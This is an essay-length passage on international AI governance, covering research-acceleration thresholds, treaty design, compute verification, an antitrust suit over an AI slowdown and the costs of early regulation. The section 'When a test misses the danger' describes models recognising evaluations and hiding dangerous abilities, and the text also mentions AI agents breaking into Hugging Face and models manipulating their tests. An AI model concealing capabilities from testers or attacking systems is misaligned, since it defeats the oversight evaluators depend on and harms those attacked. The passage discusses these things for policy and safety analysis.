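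The threshold for AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet this threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in documents for its share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than by current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

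On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is costly for a company that had just gone public. But it doesn't by itself stop a company from using a stronger model for its own research, where a threshold about research matters most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and a voluntary framework relies on their being willing.

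### When a test misses the danger

A model may pass a test because it lacks the ability being tested, because the testers didn't know how to bring that ability out, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. In the limitations section of its August report, Anthropic says its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have a dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in 80 of them with no false alarms. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2%. Now suppose half of those 80 models recognise the tests and hide the ability. The tests then detect only 40, and 60 of the 960 models that pass are dangerous, or about 6%. Repeating the tests won't help if the same models recognise them every time.

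Drafters can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of ability they fear, and by requiring new tests whenever a developer gives a model better tools or more computing time per task. They can also make the duty apply when a developer can't rule an ability out, as Anthropic did in 2025. Finally, they can count real incidents as evidence alongside test results. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in itself showed that they could attack a real company.

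### Changing a rule without a new treaty

Many treaties keep their technical details in annexes that members can amend more easily than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and an annex lists the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must monitor. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on the list. The general ban still made the attack illegal, and members added Novichoks to the annex the following year.

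Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a large majority of members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. Neither Russia nor the US seems likely to accept that for weapons. Governments can also fairly object in principle that their country could be bound by a limit its parliament never approved. A treaty could answer this objection by letting officials change a limit only within a fixed range, such as a factor of ten.

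Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the executive council, where the US and China would each have a veto. If a breakthrough made training ten times as efficient, the official could lower the limit the same day, but a government whose companies stood to benefit could use its veto to restore the old limit a month later.

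If a treaty only sets a date for review and its members can't agree on a change, the old rule stays in place, however outdated it has become. If the treaty has an expiry clause, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did, deadlock ends the rule. Expiry suits emergency powers and intrusive inspections, which ought to end unless someone can still justify them. For a compute limit, a better default would be a scheduled yearly reduction that members could cancel only by agreement, which would keep the limit roughly up to date even if they were deadlocked.

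Members could also accept a duty to meet when AI crosses a threshold, an idea that appears in the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The duty would need a deadline and someone to decide whether AI had crossed the threshold. Trager argues for permanent international bodies that monitor new technologies and propose responses, so governments don't have to start over each time.

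Such a body would sometimes be wrong. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. With moderate noise, it could do so within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Evidence of that quality can justify calling a meeting, which takes little effort, but not halting an industry.

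### Two sample triggers

For autonomous weapons, a trigger might read:

> An army may attack a person with a drone only if a human has chosen that person. If the drone loses track of the person, it must break off the attack. After any software update that affects how the drone finds or follows people, the army must retest the drone before using it again.

Suppose a pilot selects a soldier just before jamming cuts the radio link. The soldier jumps into a trench with three others in the same uniform, and the drone's software starts following one of them without detecting the switch. The drone then attacks someone no human chose, and the army may never find out. The annex could therefore set a maximum error rate, for instance that a drone may switch targets no more than once in 100 attempts in trials with similarly dressed people. Officials could tighten the limit as tracking software improved.

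This rule would leave most of Ukraine's lock-on drones legal if they passed the trials, and it wouldn't affect guns that shoot down missiles. Mass killing would still be possible, but a government would need people willing to choose the targets. At ten seconds per choice, it would take 1,000 operators just under three hours to pick out a million people.

For superintelligence, a trigger might read:

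> A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must measure every three months how much its AI systems speed up its own AI research. If the systems have doubled the pace of that research, or if the developer cannot show that they have not, it must tell the authority within three days and stop using them to build stronger models. It may resume when outside examiners agree that people can reliably stop the systems. Member governments must meet within two weeks.

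The hard case is two rival companies whose research has sped up equally. One measures the change candidly, reports that the pace has doubled, and stops, while the other chooses a more flattering method, reports a 1.9-fold speedup, and takes the lead. This could easily happen, because Tadepalli points out that developers publish different statistics on how much AI accelerates their research and have no agreed measure. Results just below the threshold are also realistic. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data, they found that AI progress had sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just short of the doubling they were looking for.

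The annex should therefore prescribe one method of measurement, and the authority's own staff should apply it. A lower threshold, at perhaps 1.5 times the normal pace, could require a report without a halt, so that the authority would still notice a company just below the main threshold. The current wording also does not cover a company that rents a rival's model to do its research and never trains a large one itself. Replacing "has trained a model" with "trains or uses a model" would include such a company.

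Even then, the trigger would not have applied to Anthropic's position in November, because the company was describing its expectations for future models. Drafters could extend the duty to any developer that expects to double the pace within six months. But that would reward companies for making cautious forecasts, or none, so the authority would have to make the forecasts itself, using the same method for every developer.

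## How could compliance be checked?

Governments could check a limit on training powerful AI more easily than a ban on autonomous weapons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. A weapon's autonomy depends largely on its software, so a legal drone and an illegal one may look identical. The best available idea for weapons is to make armies keep records that show, after an attack, that a person ordered it. For AI, governments could begin with chip registers, whistleblowers and spying, but the technology to show what the chips are being used for still needs years of work.

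### Proving that a person gave the order

Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones fairly easily, because they can see that a vehicle has no room for a crew, but a ban on autonomous attacks would be much harder to check. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and they expected armies to refuse inspections of the software anyway.

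They therefore proposed checking attacks instead of drones. The operator's console would save what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this record. A tamper-resistant device, which they call a "glass box" because its design would be public, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the record changes, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits. A second box on the weapon would log when it fired and receive the console's hash over the radio link.

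Suppose a drone kills people at a market and another government complains. The organisation asks the army for its record of that attack, computes the record's hash and compares it with the stored one. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the hash was stored. If the record shows a command before the shot, a person could have ordered it. A missing record, or a shot that came before any command, would be good evidence of a violation. The army wouldn't have to reveal anything about its other attacks.

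The hash can't show that the operator exercised any judgment, since an officer who approves 300 targets an hour would still leave a perfect record for each one. The scheme also misses any weapon that the army never registered. It suits large, reusable drones better than the ones now common in Ukraine, which blow up on their targets and would destroy their own boxes. If jamming cuts the link to a lock-on drone, the console's record shows which target the pilot picked but not which one the drone hit. Even a $20 box would add $200 million a year to the cost of Ukraine's claimed output of 10 million drones, and no organisation could inspect that many.

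### What inspectors and investigators would see

Inspectors could also visit factories, test ranges and depots. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in autonomous mode, which is hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they conclude that records, inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Their case was more convincing before the war in Ukraine, where an army can test a new targeting mode in combat and change the software the same week.

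A treaty could instead regulate features that inspectors can see, for example by requiring every armed drone to carry a working data link. Anyone who took apart a drone like Russia's V2U would see that it had none. The rule would not catch a drone that has a data link but doesn't use it.

Inspectors could also check swarm size. If each operator can direct one drone at a time and a mission takes 20 minutes, a brigade with 50 consoles can fly 150 piloted drones an hour. Inspectors who found 5,000 drones loaded in its launchers would have good reason to ask whether most were meant to fly without operators. But a console can be little more than a laptop and a headset, and an army can store its drones and launchers separately until it needs them. Ordinary trucks can also serve as launchers, as in Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bombers. A cap on launchers would make a surprise attack with a million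 drones harder to prepare, but it would do little to show whether people or software choose the targets.

After an attack, investigators can often use wreckage, witnesses and perhaps the drone's computer to establish what the hardware could do. But the software may have burned or erased itself, and the army may control the site. The army can also always say that a pilot chose the target or that the drone malfunctioned. Outside groups can still help check compliance. A network of campaign groups publishes regular monitoring reports on landmines and cluster munitions. Gubrud and Altmann regard this monitoring as the de facto verification system for the treaties on those weapons, and they wanted a similar one for autonomous weapons.

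There is little research on how to check compliance for autonomous weapons. CSET's *AI Verification* includes lethal autonomous weapons among the systems that arms control might have to check, but most of the detailed recent work concerns data centres. Gubrud and Altmann called their verification design a conceptual sketch, and it would need redesigning for cheap drones that destroy themselves.

### Finding the chips

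MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence, by Scher and colleagues, would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. The limit is on computing power, so fewer than 16 newer, more powerful chips could exceed it. Chips would count as a group if they shared a building or had links faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than an ordinary internet connection provides. Governments would have 120 days to register every such group. They would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

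Only large groups of chips are easy to find. The table's judgments about detection come from Scher and colleagues. The other columns assume that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10²⁶ (California's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
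| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

Sixteen chips draw about as much power as two or three home car chargers. The row for 1,000 chips is more worrying, because intelligence services might well miss a group of that size, and it could exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks. It would need three years to reach the level at which California's law applies, and somebody would probably have noticed it by then.

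*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites and spies need little or none, and they may be enough for the top two rows. For smaller groups, the country's own authorities would have to go through sales records, question people who build data centres and send the police after smugglers. That works well against a company hiding chips from its government but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, badly if the government is hiding them.

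New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a registered data centre, and any factory that refused inspection would have to stop production. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors similarly waited outside each other's former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles that left.

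China complicates this because it is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American export controls. Taiwan does too, since it probably couldn't sign a treaty that China had signed. But there is a precedent for solving that problem, because Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What are the chips doing?

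A registered data centre could still be training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of this problem, divides it into four tasks: confirming that a data centre did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the centre did nothing else, and that no other data centres exist. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

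They describe six "layers" of verification. Each could eventually perform all four tasks by itself, so that one could fail without ruining the rest.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own activity in a form the owner can't forge | Partial versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Someone still has to develop the analysis and perhaps the devices |
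| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Mostly ready |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | In use |

The chip features give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they require the most trust in whoever made it. China would have to believe an American company's assurance that its chips report accurately, and the US would have to believe Huawei's. Taps and sensors require less trust because both sides could examine the devices before installing them. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a capable state, and another one to two years to fit them to existing chips.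 Until then, they propose relying on on-site inspectors and switching off any chips the inspectors can't check.

Sensors let inspectors compare the work a data centre did with the work it declared. Suppose a centre did 100 units of work, judging by its power meter, but its declared jobs account for only 99. The missing unit could be a measurement error. In a centre with 100,000 chips, it could also be 1,000 chips working on something else, which would exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days, according to the table above. A 1% error would matter much less to Baker and colleagues, who consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would do about 10²⁵ calculations, ten times what MIRI would allow.

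Inspectors could check the declared jobs by rerunning random pieces of them on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the logged work is false, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including some of it, and 300 have a 95% chance. One obstacle is that the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs, so engineers need a way to tell normal variation from forgery.

The amount of communication between chips helps distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips training a model together have to exchange updates constantly, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. They say this holds for the algorithms of 2025. It would fail if somebody found a way to train with much less communication, so the draft also bans research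 on that. Reinforcement learning already makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers.

Checking what people use an existing model for is even harder. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is comprehensive. A government would also have to let foreigners look at its companies' most valuable work to check whether the companies' models were designing better AI.

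### Asking the people involved

Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal violations without any new technology. Relatively few people know how to build frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Their draft would cancel any contract that forbids staff from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries, with someone from the home government present to prevent misconduct, though that observer might also discourage candour.

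The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, and a project of 20 has an 18% chance. Loyalty matters just as much, since at 0.1% per person the larger project's chance also falls to 18%. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had a huge staff, yet it stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. AI that can do research makes exposure less likely, because a secret project needs fewer people.

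The draft's procedure for acting on tips has a surprising weakness. A "challenge inspection" would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But it needs the consent of the whole executive council, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, handles this better because its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop them.

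### What would still escape

Research on algorithms may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose looking for its results by allowing monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A government could evade this check by saving a discovery for later and keeping it out of monitored runs.

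Inspection also exposes secrets, a problem the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". An inspector who can examine a finished model might be able to steal it. Baker and colleagues propose putting the model and the inspectors' tests into a sealed computing system that reveals little more than "pass" or "fail". Chip makers already sell early versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. The technology would need to be much more secure before a government trusted it with a model that a rival's spies badly wanted.

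Military data centres are the hardest case, since many contain more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power and no army wants foreign inspectors inside. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at these sites. That is probably the only way to get armies to agree, but a government that planned to cheat would do so at one of them.

Better algorithms also shrink the groups of chips that inspectors have to find. At a threefold gain each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one in about two and a half years. To prevent this, the draft bans research into better AI chips as well as better algorithms. Baker and colleagues start with a larger group of 2,000 chips, which would take over four years to shrink to 16 at the same rate. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences, and don't expect it to stop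 anyone from gaining a dangerous ability indefinitely. That seems a more realistic job for inspectors than holding back superintelligence for decades, though it helps only if a defence exists.

### How much certainty is enough?

Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the US would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his remark to argue that rivals will make a deal only if each can confirm that the other is keeping it.

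Governments may not need to verify compliance perfectly. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that an agreement between the two countries should assume permanent distrust. She says that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models manipulating their tests, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared. They wouldn't have to agree about censorship, military AI or a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Neither government gains from losing control of its own systems, so both have a selfish reason to comply.

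That last point is the strongest part of her case, but it depends on what each government expects to gain from winning. War on the Rocks considers a pact under which the US and China would declare all large training runs. Sharing warnings makes sense if both expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead would bring a lasting monopoly. If a government believes a large enough lead would be decisive, it has a reason to hide its work, and the other side will demand much better checks.

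How soon a secret project is detected may therefore matter more than whether it is eventually detected. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering one. If the project needs a year to gain a decisive lead, they have a 72% chance of finding it in time. If AI is doing the research and the project needs only three months, the chance is 27%. This supports Wagman's preference for braking early, while a cheat would still need a long time to gain a decisive lead.

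Wagman's warning signs are harder to check than she suggests. A rival might notice a jump in computing power from outside, but it can't see how much research AI is doing or whether a model has tried to fool its testers. Wagman recognises that independent evaluators inside companies don't solve the problem of checking compliance between countries. The two governments could manage without trusting each other, but they would need access to each other's laboratories or some device whose readings both believed.

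Researchers from both countries have begun to work on that. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two sides could develop checking methods that both trust, and say that existing methods vary in maturity. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by developers of such tools, asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check, since some tools can test only one claim. Amodo has an interest in promoting the idea, but the request is reasonable because engineers can't finish a device for checking a rule that hasn't been written.

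The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours an approach that needs hardly any verification. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two countries would talk mainly to make their systems safer and learn about each other's precautions. This could start at once, and it may be as much as the two governments will accept for now. The approach offers little help if either government concludes that its security requires reaching superintelligence first.

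If governments start improving verification before they need it, they could have more kinds of agreement to choose from later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, given substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. It recommends building an incomplete system first, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. A register of large data centres and a protected channel for whistleblowers would be enough to start with, since they would catch a careless violator and perhaps a large secret project. That is enough certainty for an agreement to share warnings or slow development for a few months, but a ban that one hidden project could defeat would need far more.

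## Can acting early do more harm than good?

Acting early can do more harm than good if a rule is burdensome, hard to undo and based on a wrong guess about where the danger lies. This is a serious argument against long bans, though it is weak against measures that impose little burden, such as incident reports, which would be worth having even if a catastrophe were very unlikely. Critics also fairly object to the AI companies' proposal to slow down together, which four customers have challenged in court.

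### The case against global control

Thierer made his case in June 2023, three months after an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thinks global controls are unworkable because governments won't give up a capability their rivals are developing, and because code is much harder to contain than uranium.

He also argues that precaution does hidden harm, because some products never appear and engineers miss lessons they would have learned by trial and error. For example, an exoskeleton designed for soldiers could help a paralysed person walk. The losses could be large. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 500,000 deaths. To save more lives than that, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by just over 0.006 percentage points. If the danger were instead a catastrophe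 that killed one million people, the delay would have to lower its chance by more than 50 percentage points. The argument about lost benefits is therefore much stronger against rules aimed at smaller disasters.

Thierer would rely on constant dialogue, informal norms and many overlapping bodies, much as engineers built the internet through "rough consensus". He also suggests an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is odd for an informal approach because both rest on binding treaties. He makes an exception for killer robots, which he accepts may need some precautionary regulation.

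### Which of Thierer's predictions came true?

| What Thierer expected in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries will refuse to pause or ban AI | No government has accepted a binding limit on AI capability | Right |
| A ban on killer robots will fail to win over major powers | Russia and the US kept treaty negotiations from starting | Right |
| A strict global regulator is very unlikely | None exists, though the EU can inspect models and fine their makers | Mostly right |
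| Other sellers will undercut export controls | China is building its own chip industry, but the US still has most of the world's AI computing power | Partly right |
| Weapons will be easier to track than computing power | Inspectors could count large groups of chips but couldn't see whether a drone's software chooses targets | Mostly wrong |
| Developers are often best placed to spot new risks and warn governments | OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but the company failed to act on them | Half right |

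Thierer correctly predicted what governments would refuse to do. But he was advising the US government, whose refusal is one of the main reasons his predictions came true. A government can't use its own unwillingness as evidence that an agreement is impossible.

The world now has much of what he recommended, including a UN dialogue, leaders' declarations, company promises and a planned US-China channel for AI incidents, similar to the Cold War hotline he cites as a model. These arrangements are worth having, but years of dialogue on autonomous weapons have produced little more than an agreed description of them, and voluntary safeguards did not stop the attack on Hugging Face.

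He also recalls a philosopher's warning in 1951 that human life might end within the century unless a world government took control of all major weapons. No such government appeared and people survived, but their survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 60% chance of avoiding one for the next 50 years.

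### Would enforcement need mass surveillance?

Thierer mainly criticises Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some inventions may be so destructive that civilisation can survive them only with far stricter policing and surveillance. Thierer objects that no global body could persuade every country to accept such surveillance, and that it would miss some secret projects and frighten scientists away from useful work. It could also lead to lasting repression, and he quotes an analyst's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". If lasting tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, surveillance would be justified only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than it raised the chance of tyranny.

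Current proposals would involve monitoring far fewer people than Thierer feared. MIRI's draft agreement concentrates on data centres, chip factories and, at most, tens of thousands of specialists. Even 50,000 people would be about one in 160,000 of the world's population.

That reply gets weaker the longer a ban lasts, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and after decades they might have to search people's homes. A slowdown of a year or two would avoid this problem. Leaving AI unregulated also carries a danger of repression, because governments can use AI and armed drones to control their own people.

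### Does restraint help rivals?

The strongest military version of this worry comes from an American commission's 2021 report, cited by Thierer, which called defending against AI-capable adversaries without using AI "an invitation to disaster". Commanders raise similar objections to a ban on autonomous weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma among AI companies, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down if the other might take advantage.

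In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. Whether AI development fits that description depends on what the winner can expect. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better:

| What one side does | If its rival slows | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 10 | 0 |
| Races, believing that it can control the result | 12 | 2 |
| Races, believing that it might lose control | 5 | 2 |

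A side that expects to control the result should always race. A side that fears losing control does better by slowing if the chance *q* that its rival will slow is high enough:

10*q* > 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore change what is in a government's own interest, and checks on compliance can raise *q*. The objection also has little force against measures that slow nobody down, such as requiring a company to report a break-in by its agents.

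### Rules that arrive too soon

Lawmakers who act early may write a mistaken idea into law. From 1865, Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. The rules were meant for heavy steam engines, but they also hampered early motor cars until 1896. A permanent limit at the level of GPT-4 might have been a similar mistake. It would have blocked every more powerful model since, and none of them has yet caused a global catastrophe. The limit proposed in the 2023 letter would have lasted only six months, so a wrong guess would have done much less harm.

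Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Tomkowitz (2026) complained in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that bills before the New York City Council defined terms such as "AI model" so broadly that they could cover routine customer service software. He also wanted officials to publish clear standards before enforcing them. Both points are reasonable for ordinary software. For frontier models, though, regulators may need reports from companies before they know what standards to set, so a duty to report should probably come first.

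Rules can also protect large companies because compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $100 billion. California reduces this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

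An agreement among the leading companies themselves raises a more serious competition problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and rival leaders endorsed it, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

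Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. They have no leaked documents and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for regulation.

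American law gives the plaintiffs some support. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. The companies could answer that praising an essay is not an agreement. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that the products got worse, since Anthropic released a new model in November. The case was still at an early stage in October, when Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no court had yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

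The proposed waiver has opponents on both left and right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators nevertheless tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Another senator, Josh Hawley, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

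Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for some legal protection because fear of antitrust action may discourage even clearly useful cooperation, such as joint testing. Lawfare suggests an exemption modeled on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information. Without new legislation, regulators could still say they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating such research as automatically illegal. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) also wants legal protection for cooperation on safety and cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation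 fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

Clear permission to share warnings and test results therefore looks achievable, and it wouldn't require companies to agree on how fast to improve their products. If a slower pace is needed, a government should set it. That would answer the plaintiffs' main objection and let voters hold someone responsible for the decision.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

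*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning and adds that a focus on extinction can lead people in rich countries to overlook people in poorer countries whom AI already harms.

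In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that emphasised AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

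The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop thinking about present harms. They can't show what happens in a legislature, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to choose which topics to cover. Researchers could test the claim better by comparing hearings, budgets and bills before and after a surge of warnings about extinction.

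New York offers a small piece of evidence against the distraction claim. The state passed a law on catastrophic AI risks in 2025, and the city council still considered ten AI bills in October 2026, including some on chatbots and advertising. But the state legislature and the city council are separate bodies, so neither had to give up time for the other's subject.

### When is it worth waiting?

A measure that costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *r* is worthwhile if:

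*r* × *L* > *C*

Most objections to acting early are claims that *r* is smaller, or *C* larger, than supporters think. If controls are unworkable, *r* is close to zero. Lost medicines and lost liberty count toward *C*. A badly designed measure could even make *r* negative, for instance by leaving the least careful project in the lead, and then no value of *L* could justify it.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. A sceptic puts its chance at 0.1%, close to the median expert's figure for 2030 if AI progresses slowly. A worried person puts it at 10%, as some researchers inside AI companies do. They agree on what each measure costs and what share of the risk it would remove, so they disagree about *r* only because they disagree about the size of the risk. The costs and shares in the table are invented, except for the cost of the six-month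 halt. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American output next year, or roughly $800 billion, and the table uses half of that as the cost of the halt.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Benefit to the sceptic | Benefit to the worried person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and a crisis channel | $100 million | 1% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Independent tests of frontier models | $1 billion | 5% | $5 billion | $500 billion |
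| Six-month halt | $400 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Twenty-year ban | $20 trillion | 80% | $80 billion | $8 trillion |

Both people should support the first two measures. They disagree about the halt because their estimates of *r* differ by a factor of 100. Arguing about the halt's cost wouldn't help much, because any figure between $10 billion and $1 trillion would leave both positions unchanged. Neither person should support the ban at these figures, but the worried person should if the loss were ten times larger, as human extinction surely would be.

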